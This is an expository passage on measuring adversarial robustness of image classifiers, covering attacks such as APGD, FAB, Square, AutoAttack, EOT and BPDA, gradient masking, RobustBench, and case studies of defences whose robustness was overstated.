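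Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives on undefended MNIST networks. In their preferred version of the attack, cross-entropy always succeeded but needed an average change of 4.35, against 3.47 for the objective above. Three objectives based on probabilities failed on about half the pictures. Carlini and Wagner explain that logits change almost linearly between a picture and its adversarial example, while probabilities hardly change at first, then change very fast. The cross-entropy gradient was about 500,000 times larger near the adversarial example than near the original, so no single value of c suits the whole path. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) found the same weakness on two small CIFAR-10 networks. The attack succeeded on every picture when its objective used logits, but on only 88.62% and 93.41% when it used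 probabilities or cross-entropy.

PGD can maximise the same kind of quantity within a fixed budget, using the margin loss. Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss divides this margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, here z_(1) and z_(3):

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

In the earlier example, the pig image has logits of 2 for pig, 1 for airliner and 0 for dog, which give a margin loss of −1 and a DLR loss of −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by 200 leaves every prediction the same, but the probability of "pig" then differs from 1 by only about 10⁻⁸⁷, so the computed cross-entropy gradient is zero. The margin loss becomes −200, while the DLR loss is still −0.5. A model cannot raise its measured accuracy just by having larger logits if the attack uses a loss that does not depend on their scale.

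Rescaling the logits affects the margin loss much less than cross-entropy. PGD's ℓ∞ steps use only the signs of the gradient, and multiplying the logits by a positive constant does not change those signs for the margin loss, barring numerical overflow or underflow. The DLR loss's denominator also steers the search towards images where one wrong class rivals the true class and the third class is well behind. In Croce and Hein's tests, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single model and never more than 5 points better. DLR needs at least three classes, so it cannot test a two-class model.

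Averaged over 43 defended models, the choice of loss mattered more than the step-size rule. These are the average adversarial accuracies, where lower means a stronger attack:

| | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, fixed step size | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

### FAB and Square

PGD and APGD both climb a loss within a fixed budget. FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, start from the fact that this problem has an exact solution for a linear model. At each step, FAB treats the network as if it were linear around the current picture and estimates the distance to the boundary with each wrong class l:

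$$d_l = \frac{|z_l - z_y|}{\|\nabla_x z_l-\nabla_x z_y\|_q}$$

Here q is 1 for an ℓ∞ budget and 2 for an ℓ2 budget. For the linear classifier in the worked example, the formula gives the margin divided by ‖w‖₁. FAB steps to the nearest estimated boundary, biasing each step towards the original picture to keep the change small. Whenever it finds an adversarial example, it moves a tenth of the way back to the original and continues from there. It finishes with a short search along the line between the original and the best adversarial example.

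FAB has no step size to tune, and multiplying the logits by a constant doesn't affect it because the constant cancels out when FAB computes each step. But it still needs useful gradients.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) is a black-box attack that uses random search and only the model's output scores. It changes a square patch at a random position, pushing the picture to about the edge of the budget, and keeps the change if the scores move in the attacker's favour. Misleading gradients have no effect on it because it doesn't use gradients.

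### AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines these methods with fixed settings, so that evaluators do not have to tune anything. Its four parts are:

- APGD with cross-entropy, 100 steps, from one starting point
- APGD with a targeted form of DLR, 100 steps for each of nine target classes
- FAB, also targeted, 100 steps for each of nine target classes
- Square Attack, with up to 5,000 queries to the model

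The targeted form of APGD with DLR targets the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the unaltered picture, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes. On CIFAR and ImageNet models, it gave a lower accuracy than the untargeted form in 35 of 36 comparisons, although it had nine runs per picture and the untargeted form had five.

A picture counts as correctly classified only if the model gets it right under all four attacks. The attacks run one after another, each on only the pictures the model still classifies correctly. A picture that the model still gets right at the end has been through 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries.

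In 2020, Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to re-evaluate 49 models from recent papers on defences, not counting those with random components. For 48 of them, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the published figure. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's result was 0.03 points higher than the published figure, which came from a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. Some published figures came from only part of the test set, which could explain small differences but hardly the large ones.

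The table shows five of the models. Two are Mądry and colleagues' networks, and the others are CIFAR-10 defences by Wang and Zhang (2019), Pang and colleagues (2020) and Xiao and colleagues (2020). The CIFAR-10 budget is about 8/255 and the MNIST budget is 0.3. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Original paper |
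|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Mądry, MNIST | 98.53 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 | 89.62 |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.82 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 | 66.9 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

Weak attacks had ranked defences in the wrong order. Wang and Zhang's model was about 20 points more robust than Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network according to the published figures, but 17 points less robust under AutoAttack.

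The individual attacks fail on different models. APGD with cross-entropy left Pang and colleagues' model with 89.48% accuracy, while two other attacks reduced it to zero. FAB caused no errors on Xiao and colleagues' model, where Square was the most effective. Square was also the strongest attack on all nine MNIST models. Across all the models, APGD with targeted DLR was the most reliable attack, never more than 12 points behind the best. Combining the attacks still helped when several worked well. On Wang and Zhang's model, the best single attack reduced accuracy to 29.10%, and all four together reduced it to 26.93%.

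Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. It still greatly overestimates the robustness of some defences.

### Random defences and missing gradients

Some defences add random noise, resize the picture by a random amount or make random choices inside the network. Even a white-box attacker does not know which random draw the model will use next, so a gradient computed for one draw may be of little use for another. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages over many draws. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used it to attack randomised defences. If t is a random transformation of the input, EOT uses the approximation

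$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[L(\theta,t(x),y)\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x L(\theta,t_k(x),y)$$

At each step, the attacker computes the gradient for K separate draws and steps along their average. If the draws are independent, K = 20 makes the noise in the gradient about 4.5 times smaller but requires 20 times as many gradient computations.

Croce and Hein used K = 20 in a version of AutoAttack for randomised models. They left out FAB because it returns images so close to the boundary that a new random draw can make the classification correct again. In all nine tests on such models, the measured accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 points in seven of them. The accuracy of an adversarially trained model with a random component fell from 52.8% to 26.3%.

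Other defences contain a step with no useful gradient. Suppose a filter rounds each colour value to the nearest multiple of 0.25 before the network receives it. Values of 0.40 and 0.41 both become 0.50, so the gradient through the filter is zero and PGD's steps leave the image unchanged. Adversarial examples may still exist. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker can lower 0.40 to 0.369, which the filter rounds to 0.25. The network then receives 0.25 instead of 0.50, a change about eight times the budget.

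Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, deals with such steps. The attacker runs the real filter g when computing the model's output, but treats it as a smooth function when computing the gradient. If g(x) is close to x, the simplest substitute is a filter that changes nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \;\approx\; \nabla_u f(u)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

In the example, the attacker takes the network's gradient at 0.50 and applies it to the original value of 0.40. After enough steps in the same direction, the value crosses the rounding threshold at 0.375. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD.

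The substitute must replace the filter only in the gradient computation. Against PixelDefend, the defence based on a generative model, the attack failed completely when the substitute was also used to compute the output. With BPDA, Athalye and colleagues reduced PixelDefend's CIFAR-10 accuracy to 9%, and Uesato and colleagues found a similar result with a different attack.

### RobustBench

Results from different papers are easier to compare if every model is tested with the same attack, run in the same way. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) provides a public leaderboard for this purpose, with AutoAttack as the standard test. The leaderboard covers CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and many of the models are available to download.

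RobustBench excludes three kinds of defence:

- models whose gradients are generally zero, such as those that round their inputs
- models with random components
- models that run an optimisation procedure for each input before giving an answer

The organisers argue that uncertified defences of these kinds often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. Testing them properly can require an adaptive attack, which is designed for the particular defence and cannot be standardised. The rules exclude some serious candidates, such as DiffPure, which adds random noise to every input. The organisers accept that this may bias the leaderboard, but prefer it to publishing robustness figures that may be far too high. They say they will relax the rules if reliable standard tests for these defences become available.

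A new leaderboard entry needs a public paper and a copy of the trained model, so that the organisers can test the model themselves. Authors who have not yet shared their model can submit their own AutoAttack result, but the organisers mark it as unverified and may remove it later.

AutoAttack also prints a warning when Square lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient-based attacks reached. Square is a black-box attack and has less information than the white-box gradient attacks, so if it does better, the gradients are probably misleading. The organisers added the warning because of Xiao and colleagues' model. They ran Square on it with 30 restarts instead of one, and accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. However, the warning appears only if Square succeeds where the other attacks fail, so a model that resists all four attacks without being robust will not trigger it.

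The leaderboard has a separate column for the best known accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy measured with AutoAttack or any other valid attack. RobustBench's website invites outside researchers to submit results from other attacks and describes AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary.

### How recent papers use these attacks

Evaluating with PGD alone is still common. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls PGD the standard benchmark attack, and Durgule's 2026 study also relied on it. Other 2026 papers use AutoAttack and add further tests.

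Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, tested a network built from units that behave like coupled oscillators and start in random states. They report 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 under the randomised version of AutoAttack with K = 20. They present RobustBench scores only as context, because those come from the standard version of AutoAttack. They also ran PGD with 10 to 100 steps and five restarts, Square, attacks transferred from another network, and random noise. The PGD runs averaged only five gradients per step, so their gradients were noisier than those in the main test. Apart from the gradient averaging, nothing in the five tests was designed specifically for the oscillators.

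Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, report results for several attacks side by side, including Carlini and Wagner's (C&W). They started with an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and added different modules that adjust its internal signals. A3 is their own, and CAS and CIFS are older.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | C&W | AutoAttack |
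|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 85.04% | 56.96% | 49.12% | 47.51% | 48.19% | 44.28% |
| With CAS | 82.45% | 56.81% | 50.02% | 48.93% | 50.20% | 43.40% |
| With CIFS | 80.62% | 57.34% | 51.30% | 49.45% | 49.06% | 43.65% |
| With A3 | 84.37% | 62.43% | 58.66% | 57.01% | 52.33% | 47.28% |

The measured benefit of a module depends heavily on the attack. A3 adds 9.5 points under 20 steps of PGD but only 3.0 under AutoAttack. CAS and CIFS raise accuracy under PGD and C&W but slightly lower it under AutoAttack.

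## How can a defence look stronger than it is?

An attack may fail because no adversarial example exists within the budget, or because the attack could not find one. Measured adversarial accuracy counts both cases as correct classifications. Attacks often miss adversarial examples because of gradient masking, where the input gradient is a poor guide to finding them. Designers can cause gradient masking by accident and then mistake the failed attacks for evidence that their defence works.

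### Four ways to mask a gradient

The simplest cause is a step with no useful gradient, such as the rounding filter in the earlier example. Randomness is another cause. Suppose raising one colour value increases the loss with an average slope of 1, but a defence's random noise makes the slope vary between draws with a standard deviation of 10. If the variation follows a bell curve, the gradient from a single draw has the right sign only 54% of the time, but an attacker who averages over 100 draws gets the right sign 84% of the time.

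Long computations can also spoil the gradient. A computer calculates it by multiplying one factor for each stage of the model. If a defence has 100 stages and each halves the gradient, the result is about 10⁻³⁰ times its original size. PGD's ℓ∞ steps use only the gradient's signs, so shrinking doesn't affect them until rounding errors outweigh the gradient or the computer rounds it to zero.

In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) give an example of a long computation that defeats an attack. Their defence applied JPEG compression to each ImageNet picture 50 times in a row before classifying it. PGD at ε = 8/255 lowered accuracy only from 69.92% to 67.92% when the researchers computed gradients through all 50 rounds. When they computed gradients through a single round and tested the resulting images on the full defence, accuracy fell to 7.10%. They had argued in an earlier paper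 that repeated compression strengthens the defence.

The last cause is an irregular loss surface, where the gradient is correct at each point but useless a short distance away. Suppose the loss depends on one colour value x as

$$L(x) = 10x + 0.1\sin(1000x)$$

If the loss at perturbation x is 10x + 0.1 sin(1000x), then over a budget of 8/255 the first term raises the loss by about 0.31, while the second adds ripples only 0.1 high. But the slope is 10 + 100 cos(1000x), which is negative at about 47% of points, so an attack that follows the slope will soon get stuck on a ripple.

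Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018 that gradient masking was common. They examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, that were supposed to withstand white-box attacks but had no certified guarantee. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partially. They used BPDA for steps without useful gradients and EOT for randomness. The other two defences used adversarial training.

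Designers then began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, but often not thoroughly enough. In 2020, a team led by Florian Tramèr studied thirteen defences published at leading conferences, whose designers had tried to evaluate them adaptively. The team circumvented all thirteen with existing techniques, chosen carefully for each defence.

One of the thirteen was k-Winners-Take-All, the defence in Xiao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model. In each layer, it keeps the k largest signals and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture can alter which signals are kept, making the output jump in a way that the gradient doesn't reflect. Extra restarts of Square lowered this model's accuracy from 18.50% under AutoAttack to 7.40%. According to RobustBench, an adaptive attack left a different network with the same defence at only 0.16% accuracy, despite adversarial training.

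### A zero gradient without any defence

Ordinary computer arithmetic can mask gradients in a model that has no defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to label bubbles on ballot papers as marked or blank. The task is easy, and some of the networks became extremely confident.

For one picture of a mark, a ResNet-20 network produced a logit of 49.218 for "mark" and −48.582 for "blank". Softmax turns these logits into a probability of about e^(−97.8), or 3 × 10⁻⁴³, for "blank". The usual 32-bit format stores numbers at full precision only down to about 10⁻³⁸, and the computed probability was 0. The probability of "mark" rounded to exactly 1.

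In a two-class model, the cross-entropy gradient is proportional to the probability of the wrong class. Here that probability was 0, so the input gradient was zero everywhere and PGD had no direction to follow.

A similar-looking picture had logits of 18.516 and −18.059. The computed probability of "blank" was about 10⁻¹⁶, not zero, so this picture still had a usable gradient.

When a ResNet-20 was trained only on clearly filled and clearly empty bubbles, its gradient at the first PGD step was zero for all 1,000 such bubbles tested. A random start does not reliably fix this, because the gradient can be zero again after the first step.

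Mahmood and colleagues then ran APGD with cross-entropy and, since DLR cannot test a two-class model, with the margin loss. These are the adversarial accuracies of two ResNet-20 networks on pictures that they initially classified correctly:

| Training pictures | Attack loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bubbles only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
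| Clear bubbles only | Margin | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Ambiguous marks added | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| Ambiguous marks added | Margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The cross-entropy figures cannot be close to the true adversarial accuracy. At 255/255, the attacker can replace the whole picture, so any classifier that gives each of the two answers for at least one picture has a true adversarial accuracy of zero. In the third row, the measured accuracy also rises with the budget, whereas true adversarial accuracy can only fall or stay the same.

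This masking can distort a comparison in either direction. An evaluator who used only cross-entropy would record 100% adversarial accuracy for the first network before adding any defence. A defence that only made the network less confident would then seem to reduce its robustness. If the undefended network had moderate logits, a change that made them much larger would look like a successful defence.

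### Small gains from an added component

Masking can also be slight, and then it is easy to mistake for progress. MeanSparse is a component that its designers insert into a trained network to make it more robust. It replaces any internal signal that is close to its average value with the average itself:

$$g(a) = \begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu|\le\tau\\ a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here a is the signal, μ is its average and τ is a threshold. The designers reasoned that small variations around the average help an attacker more than they help the classifier. If μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, signals of 0.45 and 0.55 both become 0.5. The gradient through the component is zero for these signals, but a signal pushed up to 0.61 would pass through unchanged.

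The designers added MeanSparse to networks that had already been adversarially trained. RobustBench lists three of these networks both with and without MeanSparse, two for CIFAR-10 and one for CIFAR-100. The table compares the two versions of each network under two attacks.

| Base network | Base accuracy under attack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, APGD with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
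| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse seemed to add 1.0 to 2.1 points of robust accuracy. With BPDA, all three MeanSparse networks scored 0.4 to 2.1 points below their base networks. This removes the evidence for an improvement, but it does not prove that MeanSparse makes a network less robust, because the base figures are upper bounds too. The best four CIFAR-10 networks without MeanSparse are only 0.4 to 2.1 points apart, so even slight masking can change the order at the top of the leaderboard.

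A larger error affected Stable Neural ODE, a defence that adds a differential equation to the end of an adversarially trained network. The designers wanted the equation to settle into the same stable state from nearby starting points, which would cancel an attacker's small changes. Under AutoAttack, the defended network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 71.28%, against 66.56% for the base network. Evaluators then ran APGD on the base network and tested the resulting images on the defended one. Together with AutoAttack, these images lowered the defended network's accuracy to 64.20%, which is 2.4 points below the base network instead of 4.7 above it.

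RobustBench does not explain why the direct attack was weaker. One plausible reason is that an equation that shrinks the differences between inputs also shrinks the gradient, while the numerical errors made in solving it remain. Here the transferred examples supplemented the direct attack, so they could only tighten the bound.

In April 2026, the leaderboard had 99 entries for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The best known accuracy was more than 0.2 points below AutoAttack's figure for only five of them: the two MeanSparse networks, Stable Neural ODE, k-Winners-Take-All and MixedNUTS, which mixes the outputs of two networks. All five have an unusual component. The gap for MixedNUTS is only 0.37 points, and its designers found the lower figure themselves with an adaptive version of AutoAttack. The leaderboard records no adaptive attack for most of the other entries, so agreement between the two figures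 is weak evidence that AutoAttack's is accurate.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) described a defence that seemed to match or beat the best adversarially trained networks without any adversarial training. The defence makes four copies of each CIFAR image, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. It then scales them back to full size, adds random noise, shifts and colour changes, and gives all four to the network together.

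The defence also takes predictions from many of the network's layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when an attack makes the final layer mistake a dog for a car, most earlier layers still classify the picture as a dog. They used a rule called CrossMax to combine the layers' predictions, which stops a few very confident layers from determining the result.

Suppose an attack has fooled layer C but not layers A and B:

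| Layer | Dog logit | Car logit | Dog, adjusted | Car, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 20 | −20 | 0 |

A plain average gives "car" 7.3 and "dog" 1.7. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest logit, which gives the adjusted columns. It then subtracts the highest value in each column, which changes nothing here because that value is zero for both classes. It takes the middle value for each class, 0 for "dog" and −1 for "car", so "dog" wins. When CrossMax combines the layers of a single network, it replaces the middle value with one near the top, such as the third highest, because some layers are less accurate than others.

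The same example shows how CrossMax can mask gradients. Small changes to the logits of layers A and C don't affect either middle value, so the gradient depends on layer B alone. Once the attack has changed layer B's logits enough, a different layer determines the result and the gradient changes abruptly.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested their models with the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences. Three networks combined had 71.88% adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100. With light adversarial training, the figures rose to 78.13% and 51.28%, while the best models on the RobustBench leaderboard had 73.71% and 42.67%. The CIFAR-10 tests used only 128 images, which gives a standard error of nearly 4 points. The 4.4-point lead on that dataset was therefore weak evidence, even if the attack was strong enough.

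The researchers gave two reasons to think that the gradients were not misleading. First, when they altered a picture so that the model would assign it a chosen class, without tightly limiting the size of the change, the result looked like that class to people too. They argued that models with this property will also be robust. Second, they compared several versions of CrossMax and concluded that accidental gradient masking was very unlikely.

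Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe gradient masking in this defence. They trained single networks with the designers' published code and plotted how the loss changed around a picture. The loss surface was full of spikes. Fixing the random draws made it much smoother, though one large dip remained.

The researchers' main attack used a copy of the defended network that replaced CrossMax with an average of the layers' logits. They ran PGD on the copy and tested the resulting images on the real defence. The images transferred well because the two models shared all their weights. The researchers then averaged gradients over random draws, and finally used more steps, up to 100 draws per step and a loss based on the logits. They also built an attack from APGD that started with perturbations three times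 the permitted size and shrank them to within the limit before the end.

These are the accuracies on 100 test pictures at ε = 8/255:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on the copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Same, with averaged gradients | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Same, with more steps and draws and a new loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
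| Separate attack based on APGD | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Best of both attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

With a sample of only 100 pictures, the figures in the last row could be off by more than a point or two, but the 51-point fall on CIFAR-10 is far larger than any sampling error. Removing CrossMax from the gradient computation caused the largest single drop on that dataset. The recognisable pictures were real but poor evidence of robustness. Zhang and colleagues point out that many robust models have gradients that people can interpret, but that a model can have such gradients without being robust.

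### Errors in the code

Programming mistakes can make a defence look stronger than it is. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), Carlini examined Sabre, a defence accepted at a leading security conference. He noticed signs of gradient masking and traced them to an error in the designers' evaluation code. Correcting one line reduced adversarial accuracy to 0%. The designers then added a component that their paper had not described, but its code contained a second error, and changing one more line brought accuracy below that of the baseline. They changed the defence again, and Carlini reduced accuracy to 0% by disabling a single line during the attack.

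Mistakes in an attack can also make a defence look weaker than it is. The first version of Zhang and colleagues' re-evaluation reported that "Ensemble everything everywhere" had almost no robustness. Their attack ran in up to 20 rounds and limited the change in each round to 8/255, but it measured that change from the previous round's output instead of the original picture, so the total change could exceed 8/255.

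Fort (2025) found the error when he tried to reproduce the result, and he described it in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The largest change to any colour value was about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four, and could reach 160/255 after twenty. The researchers acknowledged the mistake and corrected their attack, which led to the figures of 10.9% and 13.6%.

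Fort reports a preliminary adversarial accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence, under attacks that stay within the budget. That figure is far below the original 48%, and it is compatible with the corrected result of 13.6% because the networks and attacks were different.

Fort also argues that some successful attacks should not count as errors, because the altered picture looks like the new class to people. He showed a lecture audience two attacked pictures and a short list of classes. Most people agreed with the model that the picture of a house showed a road and that the picture of the sea showed a mountain. If such cases are common, adversarial accuracy at ε = 8/255 understates how well a model matches human judgement. However, two chosen pictures with a limited list of answers cannot show how common they are. In examples from their own attack, Zhang and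 colleagues found that some of the changes were recognisable and others were not.

### Purification that partly holds up

Purification has often failed under adaptive attack, but some versions keep part of their robustness. Räber and colleagues tested defences that compress and reconstruct each ImageNet picture before an ordinary network classifies it. Some of the compression methods minimise the difference from the original picture, which tends to cause blur, while others aim for realism and replace lost detail with plausible inventions, such as the texture of leaves.

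Hyperprior is a neural compression method of the first kind, and HiFiC is a similar method designed for realism. A third method, CRDR, has an adjustable level of realism. The researchers attacked each defence in several ways, including BPDA with two substitutes for the compression step. One substitute left the picture unchanged, and the other was a U-Net, a network that they trained to imitate the compression. The accuracies at ε = 4/255 were:

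| Defence | Clean | PGD on the classifier alone | PGD through the defence | BPDA, no change | BPDA, U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 48.76% | 78.84% | 10.94% | 0.98% |
| HiFiC | 61.53% | 59.52% | 11.83% | 44.65% | 24.04% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 44.92% | 16.30% | 39.36% | 28.96% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 59.80% | 35.88% | 56.36% | 47.62% |

PGD through Hyperprior did not reduce accuracy, but an attack that ignored the compression cut it by 30 points. Replacing the gradient through Hyperprior with random numbers made little difference to the attack, so the real gradient had been useless. Accuracy fell to almost zero when the attack used the U-Net's gradient instead.

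By contrast, attacks on high-realism CRDR were stronger with its own gradients than with either substitute, which suggests that its gradients were informative. The best adaptive attack used gradients from CRDR at a different realism level and reduced accuracy to 34.50%.

That figure came from ten-step attacks, and longer attacks lowered it. On a sample of 5,000 pictures, PGD through high-realism CRDR left 36.10% accuracy after 10 steps, 23.30% after 50 and 19.22% after 400. At ε = 8/255, accuracy after 400 steps was 6.46%. The defence therefore kept some robustness, but much less than it appeared to have after ten steps.

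Räber and colleagues attribute this robustness to realism. They argue that realistic pictures stay close to those the classifier saw in training, and that the invented detail obscures the attacker's changes. Low-realism CRDR had only 7.68% accuracy after 400 steps. It was also less accurate on unaltered pictures, but this does not explain the whole gap, since dividing each figure by that accuracy still gives about 31% for high realism and 17% for low realism. Realism cannot be the only factor, because HiFiC was less robust than the low-realism version of CRDR.

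The researchers also argue that masking cannot explain CRDR's results, because PGD brings its accuracy close to zero when the budget is large enough. This shows that the gradients carry some information, but PGD may still miss adversarial examples at a small budget. CRDR's loss surface was about six times as variable as the classifier's own, at both levels of realism. At ε = 16/255, BPDA with the U-Net reduced accuracy to 7.98%, compared with 13.93% for PGD through the high-realism version. The researchers accept that some masking remains.

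Räber and colleagues added CRDR to eleven networks that were already robust, all among the best ImageNet models from RobustBench. Accuracy under PGD fell for every model at every budget they tried.

Diffusion models also produce realistic pictures, but defences based on them are much harder to test. According to Räber and colleagues, Lee and Kim broke DiffPure in 2023 and proposed an improved version, but tested it only with the attack that had broken the original. Räber and colleagues ran a small test of a simplified form of the improved defence at ε = 8/255. BPDA with a U-Net did not work, probably because the diffusion model's output varies so much between runs. PGD with averaged gradients worked better. Of 64 pictures that the model had classified correctly before the attack, the model still classified an average of 28.1% correctly during the second half of a 100-step attack. Since the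 model's clean accuracy was 70.7%, this is about 20% of all pictures.

Only 14.1% of the 64 pictures were classified correctly at every step, which corresponds to about 10% of all pictures. The lower figure is more relevant if an attacker can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. The test took two days on two A100 processors, or one day per processor for every 16 pictures. At that rate, a single processor would need more than eight years to attack all 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set.

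## How can an evaluator check a claim of robustness?

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a checklist of common mistakes in testing defences, but the mistakes continued. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) point out in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that the thirteen defences Tramèr's team circumvented in 2020 came out after the checklist. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) still describe progress against small perturbations as slow and often hindered by evaluations that lack rigour, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*.

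An evaluator can start checking a reported figure with the easiest checks, which compare the attack's results with facts that hold for every classifier. If the attack passes, the evaluator can then design a stronger one for the particular defence.

### Tests that any sound evaluation passes

**With an unlimited budget, accuracy must fall to zero.** An attacker with no limit can replace the whole image, so unless the classifier always gives the same answer, an attack that still fails is faulty. The ballot-paper network that kept 100% accuracy at 255/255 failed this test. Accuracy must also never rise as the budget grows. For some datasets, the evaluator can set a tighter limit. Carlini and colleagues note that the median ℓ2 distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest image with a different label is less than 9, so it is not credible to claim that attacks on a defence need a larger median distance.

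**More attack steps must never raise the classifier's accuracy.** An attack that keeps the best image it has found can only match or improve on its earlier result. PGD should also do better than FGSM, because it takes many steps and FGSM takes one. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking whether accuracy falls. If it does, the attack had not converged. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at 8/255, white-box attacks usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but some defences have needed a million. A threat model does not justify stopping early, because hardly any real attacker could compute 100 steps but not 1,000. If accuracy stays level as steps are added, only this attack has stopped improving, and another loss or starting point may still do better.

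**White-box attacks should do at least as well as black-box attacks.** A white-box attacker can always ignore the gradients and run the black-box attack, so AutoAttack prints a warning when Square, its black-box attack, does better than its white-box attacks. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the attacks picture by picture, then checking what the pictures that only the black-box attack succeeded on have in common.

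A low success rate for a black-box attack does not by itself show that a classifier is robust, because defences can hinder these attacks too. Randomised defences and defences that round their output scores both do this. Some black-box attacks need only the predicted class, which makes them harder to block by accident, but they use many more queries than attacks that rely on scores.

**Random noise must cause fewer errors than an optimised attack.** Carlini and colleagues recommend trying at least 10,000 random changes per picture. If one of them causes an error that the attack missed, the attack needs to be improved. Finding no errors this way is only weak evidence that none exist. If one in 100,000 of the allowed changes causes an error, the chance that 10,000 random draws all miss is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90%.

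The evaluator also needs to check that the attack works on an easier target. Designers often add parts to a network for reasons other than security, such as recovering lost clean accuracy. Carlini and colleagues advise removing the defence, keeping these parts, and attacking the resulting network. If the attack still fails, these parts are probably obstructing it. With a randomised defence, the evaluator can first fix the random draw and confirm that the attack succeeds. A new attack should also succeed against a model built to be weak.

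Carlini and colleagues warn against judging a defence by whether it satisfies every item on their checklist. They expect that some useless defences would do so, and Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training did not, even though it was one of the strongest defences at the time.

### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues turned several of these checks into measurements that software can make while an attack runs. Each of their six indicators corresponds to one way a gradient attack can fail.

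| Indicator | When it fires | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The input gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more very close to the picture | Average over random draws (EOT) |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later picture that is not one | Return the best picture found |
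| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps made at least 1% of the total progress | More steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The result fools the stand-in model used for the attack, but not the real defence | Attack the whole defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

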